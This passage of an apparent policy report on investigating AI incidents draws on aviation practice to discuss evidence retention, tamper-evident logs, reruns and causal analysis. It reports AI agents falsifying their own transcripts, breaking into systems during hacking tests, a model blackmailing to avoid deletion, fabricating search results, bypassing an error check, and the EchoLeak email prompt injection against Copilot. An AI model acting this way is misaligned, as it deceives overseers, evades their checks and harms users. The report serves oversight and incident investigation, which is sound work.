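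METR is conducting a separate inquiry into break-ins by Anthropic's models during hacking tests. It does not appear to have published the results. Its *Updates* listed no such report by 23 November, and its home page featured none on 5 December. Aviation investigators have a year to publish, so METR is not slow by that standard, but no rule sets a deadline for it or requires an interim statement.

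On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee, wrote to Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

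Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable, but it does not explain why nobody outside the company except METR can check the redactions. When Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 with passages removed, METR (2026) read the full version and commented on whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for removing them. A third party could do the same for METR's own reports. A judge or a cleared official could read both versions, hear the company's objections and decide what stays redacted, much as the NTSB decides about trade secrets.

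Developers do not always need to redact so much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for an exercise in February and March 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Is METR too close to the companies?

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR also has too few people and, Gyges argues, is too close to Anthropic's staff to judge them.

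METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accounting firm would not let someone audit a company run by close friends or former partners, and asks METR to hire an outside firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR says it reduces these conflicts where it can and discloses the rest, but an outside review would be more convincing because people are poor judges of their own loyalties.

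Keeping investigators independent is difficult because few qualified people lack ties to AI developers. The field is small and new, and much about training the most capable models can be learned only at the companies that do it. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, used to work at OpenAI. An investigator with no connection to any developer might miss a falsified transcript or accept a bad explanation of how training works. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that evaluators' expertise matters as well as their access.

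The shortage of experts justifies hiring people with ties to the AI industry, but not letting them investigate their friends. Aviation has the same shortage, and the NTSB hires airline executives but bars them from cases in which they have a financial stake. A body investigating AI failures could extend that rule to close personal relationships and recent employers. It could also put at least one person from outside the field on each team. Someone who has studied chemical explosions, for example, can tell when a company has not answered a question, even without knowing how to read a model's reasoning.

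A waiting period before investigators could join a company they had examined would also help keep them independent. Some good candidates would refuse the job because of it, since developers pay far more than non-profits, but a year is probably short enough to avoid putting off most of them.

The funding argument is a weaker part of Gyges' case. METR lives on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. Gyges traces an indirect link through Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR separated in 2023, as well as a RAND programme that later gave METR $10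 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

METR had other sources of funding, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It depends more directly on developers for access, because however much money it has, it cannot study a model that the developer will not let it run.

Evaluators disagree about whether they should accept payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that they should be fairly compensated, as in older industries. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation, though it says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects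 to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the people who run the project may feel that their budget depends on it. Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use AI, so it has a wider interest in keeping their trust in the technology. Industry money is not always a problem. US national banks pay for their federal supervisors through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose the supervisor or stop paying after a harsh report. AI developers could contribute to a common fund on the same terms.

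Gyges is right about staffing. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of employees. Hiring more people would help, but even the NTSB depends on companies for much of its expertise. A larger METR would still need Anthropic's engineers to explain Anthropic's systems, and it would need outside experts, RAND's remedy, to check what those engineers said.

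METR also has to protect what it learns. Earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that knew the secrets of several competing developers would be an obvious target, so a developer has some grounds for limiting what leaves its offices. That is a reason for evaluators to work on site with secure equipment, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, but not for the company to decide what they conclude.

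Revocable access is the most serious of these weaknesses. METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November is some evidence that it will speak up anyway. But the researchers who investigated OpenAI admitted that concern about future access had affected their drafting, and any evaluator in their position would feel the same pressure. A law could remove much of this pressure by requiring developers to give outside investigators access after a serious incident, and by giving someone other than the developer the power to choose and dismiss them.

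## Preserving and obtaining the evidence

A legal right of access is of little use to investigators if the records no longer exist. Aviation law has long specified what companies must record and keep. US airliners carry one recorder for cockpit sound and another for flight data, in cases that can survive an hour in a 1,100°C fire. After an accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and the maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody of them. Nobody may move the wreckage before then except to free people, protect it from further damage or keep the public safe. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memos about the accident until the board allows it to discard them.

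NTSB investigators can enter the site, take parts away for testing and inspect a company's files. If a company or witness refuses to cooperate, the board can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. The outside evaluators who examined AI failures in 2026 had none of these powers.

### An overwritten cockpit recording

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*. The crew returned safely to Portland, Oregon, but the cockpit voice recorder kept running and recorded over any sound more than two hours old.

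Someone had to pull a circuit breaker to cut the power and save the recording. KION reported that the airline sent a maintenance team to the recorder, but the team arrived at about the two-hour mark. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB chair, told reporters that there was "nothing on the cockpit voice recorder", according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

Two hours of recording is usually enough when an aircraft crashes, because the crash cuts the power and stops the recorder. It was too short for flight 1282, which landed safely with its recorder still running. Most AI failures are more like flight 1282 than a crash, because the system keeps running and its old records keep expiring while nobody knows anything has gone wrong.

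The NTSB had been asking for 25-hour recorders since 2018, after it lost the cockpit sound from an airliner that almost landed on a crowded taxiway in San Francisco. Europe already required them on aircraft built after 2021. The FAA proposed the same standard in late 2023 but only for new aircraft, which would have left out much of the existing fleet (Associated Press, 2024). In May 2024 Congress required the longer recorders on existing airliners too, within six years. In its final report on flight 1282, the NTSB asked for better airline procedures as well as longer recordings, which give people more time to save the sound but still depend on someone doing so.

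Investigators also lacked evidence from the factory. Boeing staff had removed the panel without documenting it and had not put back four bolts that secured it, according to FLYING. The NTSB could not establish who had done the work. Boeing kept its factory security video for only 30 days, and the work had taken place the previous September, so the footage from that time was gone before the investigation began.

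### What to keep after an AI failure

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for AI. Developers and deployers would keep full activity logs, documents describing the system and its changes, and information about the tools an agent used. A first incident report would contain only the less sensitive parts, such as a redacted log and the exact version of the model. Investigators could ask for the rest if the case warranted it.

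Several organisations usually hold the evidence between them, and each sets its own rules for deleting it:

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts, including the model's reasoning | Developer and sometimes deployer; the user has the visible part | Often 30 days when a business uses the model through its own software; sometimes not stored at all |
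| System prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's) | Developer for its own chatbot; deployer for other products | Until someone changes them, unless the company archives old versions |
| Model version and weights | Developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Until the holder deletes them |
| Sampling settings | Whoever runs the software that calls the model | As long as the transcript, if anyone recorded them |
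| Tool and network logs | Tool provider, cloud host and deployer | Varies; Amazon's cloud shows account actions for 90 days by default |
| Monitoring alerts | Developer, deployer or a security supplier | Varies with company policy |
| Training records | Developer | Varies; saved copies of a partly trained model take up a lot of space |
| Staff messages | Developer and deployer | From hours to years, depending on company policy |

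An agent's transcript needs to cover the software around the model as well as the conversation. That software assembles the model's instructions, filters its output and passes its commands to other programs. Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of each component. Otherwise an investigator may be unable to tell whether the model wrote a harmful command or the software garbled a harmless one.

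Investigators need system prompts because a company can change them in minutes and alter a product's behaviour everywhere. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said someone had modified Grok's system prompt. An investigator with only the model's weights and the users' messages could have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

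Sampling settings control how a model chooses among possible next words. The main one, the temperature T, turns the model's score z for each word into a probability p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If two words have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the second one 27 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 12 percent of the time at 0.5. An investigator who reruns a failure at the wrong temperature may therefore misjudge how likely it was. Some systems also record the random seed, the number that determines which words the model picks from those probabilities. Even with the same seed, differences in hardware can change the result, so a rerun cannot replace the original transcript.

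Tool logs can show effects that the agent's transcript misses. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They also want developers to record how the agent got access, because being given a password by the user is very different from finding one. Outsiders hold some of this evidence. The Philadelphia police, for example, have the record of the false murder tip.

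Investigators would also need a history of a model's training to explain why it changed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes had combined to cause this, although each had looked beneficial on its own. Without a log of those changes, an outsider would not know which combinations to test.

Staff messages can show who saw a warning and why they did not act on it, but these messages may disappear quickly. Google let employees' chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours, and in 2023 a federal judge found that it had wrongly failed to preserve such chats for a lawsuit. In aviation, the duty to keep internal documents begins with the accident, before any investigator asks for them.

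*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which a woman collapses at home while her care robot wanders about without calling for help. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what happened. In 2017, the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had already proposed a remedy, which was to fit each robot with an "ethical black box" that continuously records what its sensors detect and the state of its control system.

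This would work better for robots than for chatbots, because anyone who has the robot also has its recorder, whereas a chatbot's records are on the developer's computers and the family would still have to ask for them. But the proposal would also make manufacturers decide what to record before they sell the product, which would work equally well for a chatbot.

### How long to keep it

Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Darinor's practitioner's guide, *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), also gives 30 days as OpenAI's published default for software that connects directly to its models. Both companies offer approved customers zero data retention, under which the developer does not normally store prompts or outputs. This protects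 confidentiality but can leave the deployer with the only copy of this material.

Anthropic took ten weeks to discover the false police tip and seven months to discover one of its models' break-ins, both much longer than 30 days. The transcripts survived because both incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same things under the 30-day default, Anthropic might have had nothing left to examine.

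Ezell and colleagues would balance the value of complete logs against privacy and the cost of storage. For text, the cost is small. Suppose people have a billion conversations a day and each takes up 10 kilobytes:

1,000,000,000 × 10 kilobytes = 10 terabytes a day

Ninety days of conversations would take up 900 terabytes, which would cost $18,000 a month to store at $20 per terabyte per month, roughly the list price of ordinary cloud storage. Backups, images and long agent runs could multiply the bill many times over, but a large developer could still afford it, so privacy is a better reason than cost to delete the conversations.

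How long to keep logs therefore depends on the risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for longer when an agent handles money, has access to a user's accounts or works with dangerous information. A year would have covered all of Anthropic's known delays, and seems reasonable for agents that can act on other people's systems. Ordinary conversations could have a shorter limit, with deletion stopping automatically after an alert or a credible complaint. Unlike the circuit breaker on flight 1282, this safeguard would not depend on someone remembering to use it.

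An automatic stop on deletion would not help if the complaint came after the conversations were gone. The man in the invented case stops taking his medication after three months of talking to a chatbot. If he deletes the conversations and his family complains a year later, the developer may have no copy left. Chatbot companies could let users choose a longer retention period, though people rarely expect to need evidence of their own illness.

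New guidance to US prosecutors gives companies another reason to keep records. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its staff and its AI did (Robinson, 2026). They should ask whether zero data retention was a reasonable choice given the risks, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. The guidance applies to companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026).

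But the guidance requires no particular recordkeeping procedure (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A company may keep more records if it expects to face prosecutors, or fewer if it worries more about private lawsuits, whereas an airline cannot choose how much its cockpit recorder keeps.

### Keeping logs out of an agent's reach

Unlike an aircraft, which does not edit its own flight recorder, an AI agent with enough access to a computer can alter the files that describe its actions. It might do this without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting old logs that look unimportant when told to free up disk space. OpenAI's agents went further and falsified some of their own transcripts.

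The simplest protection is to copy each log entry, as soon as it exists, to a separate system where the agent cannot change or delete it. Darinor recommends making the copy in the harness, the software that runs the agent. The harness handles every input before it reaches the model and every command before it takes effect.

Companies can also make later changes to a log detectable. Each entry gets a short fingerprint, calculated from its own contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

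hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and ‖ joins the two. H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a fixed-length string and almost certainly gives a different string if even one letter changes. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 1,000, the recalculated fingerprints from 40 onwards no longer match the recorded ones.

An agent that controlled the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as an investigation board. The outsider could later verify the log without having seen any of the conversations. This method cannot detect an entry that was false when the agent wrote it, so investigators also need a record from another source.

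Investigators can check an AI agent's transcript against network logs. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to route any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. If the transcript shows three visits to a website and the gateway recorded five, investigators know that the transcript is incomplete. The NTSB similarly compared the two aircraft's recorders after the Potomac collision.

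The agencies devote the fifth of their ten practices to collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. The steps Hoefer lists from the guidance include preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs and reconstructing what the agents did. The agencies also want companies to secure the monitors and to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings.

Two of their other recommendations could destroy evidence if companies followed them carelessly. One is to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, which limits what they can leave behind for one another. The other is to build ways to terminate them quickly. Both are sensible, but a company that wipes a machine or shuts down an agent may lose whatever was in memory. The company should continuously copy logs off the machine and, when it is safe, save the machine's state before erasing it.

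The agencies wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The guidance would have helped at OpenAI, but it applies little to cases where a chatbot harms a lonely user.

### Users' privacy and developers' secrets

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so an investigation could expose far more private information than a cockpit recording does. Federal law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, and the board publishes a transcript of only the relevant parts. An AI board could likewise read a whole conversation but quote only what it needed to explain the failure.

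Privacy is easiest to protect when the person who was harmed, or a relative if that person has died, agrees to share the conversation. It is harder when investigators need other people's conversations to find out whether the same thing happened elsewhere. They could take a random sample, have the developer remove names and other identifying details, and read it on the developer's premises. Removing these details does not always hide who someone is, so investigators should have to justify the size of each sample.

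Blanket preservation is a poor alternative. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, which affected a vast number of people with no connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its obligation to save new chats ended that September. A board that acted early could usually request far less data.

European data protection law makes it hard for companies to keep personal data they no longer need, but allows them to keep what EU or member state law requires. A legal retention period would therefore give developers a stronger legal basis for keeping such data than a voluntary one, but only if the EU or a member state set it, so an American law would not qualify.

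Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse investigators access, because investigators can read a document without publishing it. The most sensitive item is usually the model's weights, since a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators use the model at the developer's offices or through a purpose-built secure connection. A board could then test the model without holding a copy. It would still need proof that it was testing the right version, which a fingerprint of the weights recorded at release could provide.

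### When the evidence is somewhere else

Open-weight models reverse the usual problem. Anyone can download the original weights, including investigators, but the transcripts are on the computer of whoever ran the model. That person may be unidentified, and may have modified the model, kept no logs or used it to commit a crime. If the computer was rented, the cloud host may know which customer rented it and when that machine sent data to a victim, but not what instructions the model received. Requiring developers to retain records would not help in these cases. Requiring cloud hosts to do so would at least help investigators find the operator of a rented machine.

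Users have some of the evidence even when a developer runs the model. Ezell and colleagues mention browser settings, the permissions a user gave an agent and the software on the user's computer. They suggest asking users to volunteer this information, as other software does after a crash. That seems right for private individuals, since a power to search the homes of people harmed by a chatbot would discourage them from coming forward. Businesses that deploy agents have a weaker claim to be exempt from compulsory searches.

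Evidence is harder to obtain when it is spread across several countries. A German user might be harmed by an American company's model running on computers in Ireland. Annex 13 sets out how states should cooperate after an air crash, but there is no equivalent for AI. The treaties through which governments obtain electronic evidence from each other are meant for criminal cases, so a board that does not investigate crimes could not normally use them. The process is also slow. In 2013 a White House review group estimated that the US took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests, by which time a log kept for only 30 days would have been deleted.

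Developers may also withdraw the model itself, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, although an encrypted model could still be run later. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. The promise is useful, but investigators might also need the old harness, filters and system prompt, and computers that can still run them.

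A company that holds evidence may not last. Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, announced bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said that user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

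Keeping children's conversations from a new owner protects their privacy, but those conversations could include the most important evidence of how chatbots harm children. Courts can order a failing developer to preserve what existing lawsuits need, but nobody can request the records of a harm that has not yet come to light. A law could require the developer to give sealed records of known incidents to a neutral custodian, which would release them only to authorised investigators. It could also require the developer to set aside money for this before it pays other creditors.

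### Asking, contracting and compelling

Investigators can get evidence because a company volunteers it, because a contract promises it or because the law requires it. The main difference is in what they are likely to miss:

| Type of access | What investigators would probably get | What they would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Whatever the company is willing to show, perhaps within days | Anything it prefers to withhold |
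| Contractual | The records the agreement describes | Other subjects, and records held by companies that did not sign |
| Compulsory | Records from every holder within the law's reach, including unwilling ones | Deleted records, many records abroad, and files that investigators do not know exist |

Voluntary access can work well when a company has reason to cooperate. Microsoft, for example, gave the Cyber Safety Review Board enough information for a damaging report. The main advantage is speed, because investigators can interview engineers while they still remember what they did and collect logs while they still exist. But a company can stop cooperating at any point, and investigators may hesitate to press for records that would embarrass it.

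A contract gives investigators something to rely on when a company becomes uncomfortable. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR staff work inside the company, where they can learn what records exist before deciding what to request. But a developer can promise only its own records. If an Anthropic model harmed people through another company's product, METR would need that company's cooperation to see its system prompt and tool logs.

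Only compulsory powers can get records from every company involved, but they can be slow if a company fights a subpoena in court. OpenAI agreed to give the outside investigators fuller data a month after the attack. If those transcripts had been subject to a 30-day limit, most would already have expired, and a legal dispute could have taken much longer.

A board therefore needs a way to stop deletion before it argues about access. American criminal investigators can already require communications companies to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while the government seeks a court order. An AI board could have a similar power over developers, deployers and cloud hosts. A preservation request would do little harm to privacy, because the board could not see the records until it had met the legal test for access.

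Rights of entry would help investigators find records that nobody outside the company knows about. A subpoena for named documents would not have revealed Boeing's study of fuel-tank heating to the TWA 800 investigators. At an AI company, entry would mean supervised access to the building and to internal search tools, incident channels and log systems. With that access, the investigators at OpenAI could have looked for all the relevant transcripts on their first visit.

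A board with these powers could still begin by requesting evidence, and most companies would probably cooperate if they knew it could compel them. It would not need its own power to punish companies that destroyed evidence, because US law already makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify records in order to obstruct a federal agency's investigation.

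## Finding out why a model failed

Complete records show what happened, but investigators still have to work out why. Transport boards usually start with a timeline. They list the explanations that could fit it, run tests to rule some out, and then ask what people and organisations did to make the failure possible. In 2018 the NTSB used this method on a crash in which software was driving, so the case is a useful guide for AI.

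### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo and put an employee, the operator, in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The account here comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators used the car's data to reconstruct the last six seconds:

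| Seconds before impact | What the car's data showed |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
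| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Whenever the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber also had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

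Uber built in the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe.

The operator told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed no activity, and her video streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. A camera in the car showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds.

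Investigators ruled out fatigue, inexperience and mechanical faults. They also ruled out drugs and alcohol, though the evidence was weaker because a police officer had examined the operator but nobody had tested her blood. To find out what an attentive driver could have seen, police drove the same car at night towards an officer holding a bicycle, and the driver saw the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

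The investigation also considered what would have happened if Volvo's own emergency braking had been on. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but the British test centre Thatcham Research reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a dummy.

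So much depended on one distracted person because of Uber's management decisions. About five months earlier, the company had gone from two operators per car to one. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year. People are also bad at watching a machine that seldom needs their help, and the operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times.

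### One probable cause or several

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

This ranking is hard to reconcile with the board's own analysis. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, opened the meeting by calling the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*. Visual Expert, a human factors website, found the board's conclusion surprising because the board had accepted research showing that people lose vigilance when they monitor automation. If most people would eventually stop paying attention in that role, replacing the operator would not have made the next test much safer.

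Naming a probable cause has some value because it makes the board decide what mattered most and gives the public a clear answer. If the board lists many factors as equally important, each organisation can blame the others. But the ranking is a judgement, and a board could rank the same causes differently. After the Potomac collision, the NTSB ranked the FAA's failures above the helicopter crew's.

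Canada's Transportation Safety Board lists causes and contributing factors together, without choosing one as the probable cause. That would suit AI better than naming a single cause, because a board that had to name one might often write that the model disobeyed its instructions, which is true of many failures and suggests no remedy. Listing each factor with the strength of the evidence for it would be more useful.

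### Five layers of explanation

For an AI failure, investigators can look for causes in five places: the task and instructions, the tools and permissions, the model's reasoning, its training, and the company's decisions. The Tempe crash fits the same scheme, if design takes the place of training:

| Layer | Tempe crash | Attack on Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task and instructions | The operator had to watch a car that rarely needed help | Many of the hacking exercises were impossible to solve as intended |
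| Tools and permissions | Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Agents could leave messages for one another in an internal system |
| Reasoning | The system lost track of the woman each time it reclassified her | Agents expected a scorer to fail them for taking shortcuts |
| Training or design | The system did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk | Earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating |
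| Company decisions | Uber went from two operators to one and rarely checked on them | Staff let a test continue after an alert in June |

Each layer suggests a different remedy, and fixing one may be enough to prevent a particular failure. Volvo's brakes would probably have saved the woman in Tempe even though the operator was watching television. But a company that fixes only the layer closest to the accident may soon have a different-looking accident with the same origin.

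Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent failures into three classes. System factors are present every time the agent runs, and include its training data, its training methods, its system prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to one run, and include an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page containing hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

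They divide cognitive errors into four kinds, illustrated by an agent that adds a payment system to a website. The agent makes an observation error if it overlooks code that already does part of the job, and an understanding error if it misses that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly. It makes a decision error if it builds its own form for card details when a safer one is available, and an execution error if it chooses the right plan but forgets to handle failed payments.

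Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a real weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. The email was a contextual factor, and the lack of an effective filter was a system factor. The cognitive error is less certain. The model may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or it may have recognized that they came from an outsider and followed them anyway. Public information doesn't show which happened, and Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the model's reasoning and detailed logs.

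The three classes leave out much of what the NTSB found at Uber. Ezell and colleagues treat a company's design choices as system factors, but they have no separate class for decisions such as cutting staff or ignoring a warning. The aviation scheme they cite as a precedent includes supervision and organisational influences. An AI board should add both categories, because a company can correct a system prompt and still have nobody checking the next one.

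### How many reruns are enough

AI investigators have one great advantage over the NTSB, which cannot crash the same aircraft again. If they have the model and its original surroundings, they can rerun a failure as often as they can afford to. (The outside investigators at OpenAI could not, because the company had withdrawn the main model.)

A rare failure takes a lot of reruns to reproduce. If it happens with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

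1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p in each run, investigators need about 3/p runs. A failure that happens once in 100 runs takes about 300 runs to find, and one that happens once in 10,000 takes about 30,000, which would cost $150,000 at a hypothetical $5 a run. If investigators try 200 times and see nothing, they have shown only that the failure probably happens in fewer than 1.5 percent of runs, so the complaint could still be true.

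Investigators can often save compute by restoring the transcript and files to a point shortly before the failure and rerunning only the rest. If the agent fails in one of every 20 runs from that point, about 60 runs should be enough to reproduce the failure at least once. Investigators can then repeat this from earlier and later points to find the step at which failure became likely.

Reruns are most useful when investigators change one condition and compare the results. Suppose an agent deletes files it should have left alone in 12 of 200 reruns, but in only 2 of 200 after investigators remove a sentence telling it to finish no matter what. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so the sentence probably matters. The measured failure rate fell by five percentage points, but the true drop could be anywhere from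 about one to nine.

The result leaves several other questions open:

- **Whether the problem is solved.** The remaining failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. Over a million tasks, that would mean between about 1,000 and 36,000 failures.
- **Why the sentence mattered.** Removing it also made the instructions shorter and perhaps less like a test. Investigators could replace it with a harmless sentence of the same length to check.
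- **Whether it caused the original incident.** Taken at face value, the counts suggest that about ten of the twelve failures would not have happened without the sentence. They cannot show whether the original incident was one of the ten.
- **Whether the investigators got lucky.** If they made 20 such comparisons and none of the changes had any effect, there would still be about a one in five chance of finding at least one gap this large. They should repeat any promising result with fresh runs.

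A change that makes no difference can also mislead investigators. If either of two sentences is enough to trigger the failure, removing only one won't prevent it, and investigators may wrongly conclude that neither contributes. They need to try removing both at once.

These effects can be large. Researchers had found that Claude Opus 4.1 would blackmail people in a fictional scenario in which it faced deletion. Its instructions told it to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86 to 18 percent. The instruction accounts for most of the blackmail in that test, but the remaining 18 percent still needs explaining.

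### Tracing a failure to training

Changing the instructions can show what set off a failure, but not why the model was prone to it. To find out why, investigators may have to examine its training. The easiest first step is to search the training data for examples of the behaviour. A match shows that the model could have learned it there, but a large model trains on so much text that investigators could find a match for almost anything.

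Retraining the model without the suspect data is a much better test, but it is very expensive. Two training runs on the same data can also produce somewhat different models, so one comparison may not be enough. Investigators could save money by repeating only the last stage of training or by using a smaller model, though a smaller model may not fail in the same way. If the developer has kept copies of the model from different points in training, investigators can test each one to see when the behaviour appeared, then look at what the developer changed around that time.

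Another approach is interpretability research, which studies the numerical activity inside the model. Researchers might find a pattern that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. This can reveal influences that the model never puts into words. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* includes a warning from Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, that a model may not have one coherent motive to find. One part of it could drive an action while another represents the same action as wrong.

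### Telling a mistake from misbehaviour

If a company's model deletes the code that monitors it, the model may have been trying to make a program run faster or to escape supervision. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for the attempt to tell these explanations apart. It defines a mistake as harm the AI system caused unknowingly, and misalignment as a bad action the system took knowing it went against the user's intent.

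The two causes need different remedies. If the model was confused, the company can block destructive commands until a person approves them. If it was trying to escape supervision, it might find a way around the block, so the company would need stronger and more expensive controls.

The post describes ten alarming cases that turned out to have less sinister explanations. In one, testers gave Claude Opus 4.5 fake defamatory material about Anthropic, and the model then made up search results. It had treated the material as the kind of attack it was trained to ignore, though its response looked like a cover-up.

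One of the ten explanations is that Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risks. That may be less worrying than a plot against its developer, but the harm to someone whose files it deleted would be the same, so a board should investigate such cases as seriously as deliberate misbehaviour.

The post's most detailed example concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Researchers asked it to add an automatic error check to some software and save the change. The software already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model was supposed to fix the errors, but in 13 percent of runs it bypassed the check instead.

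The researchers suspected that the model was avoiding work. If so, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. They also considered whether it had misunderstood the task. If it had, it should sometimes have advised others to leave the errors alone, but it never did. They concluded that the shortcut was intentional.

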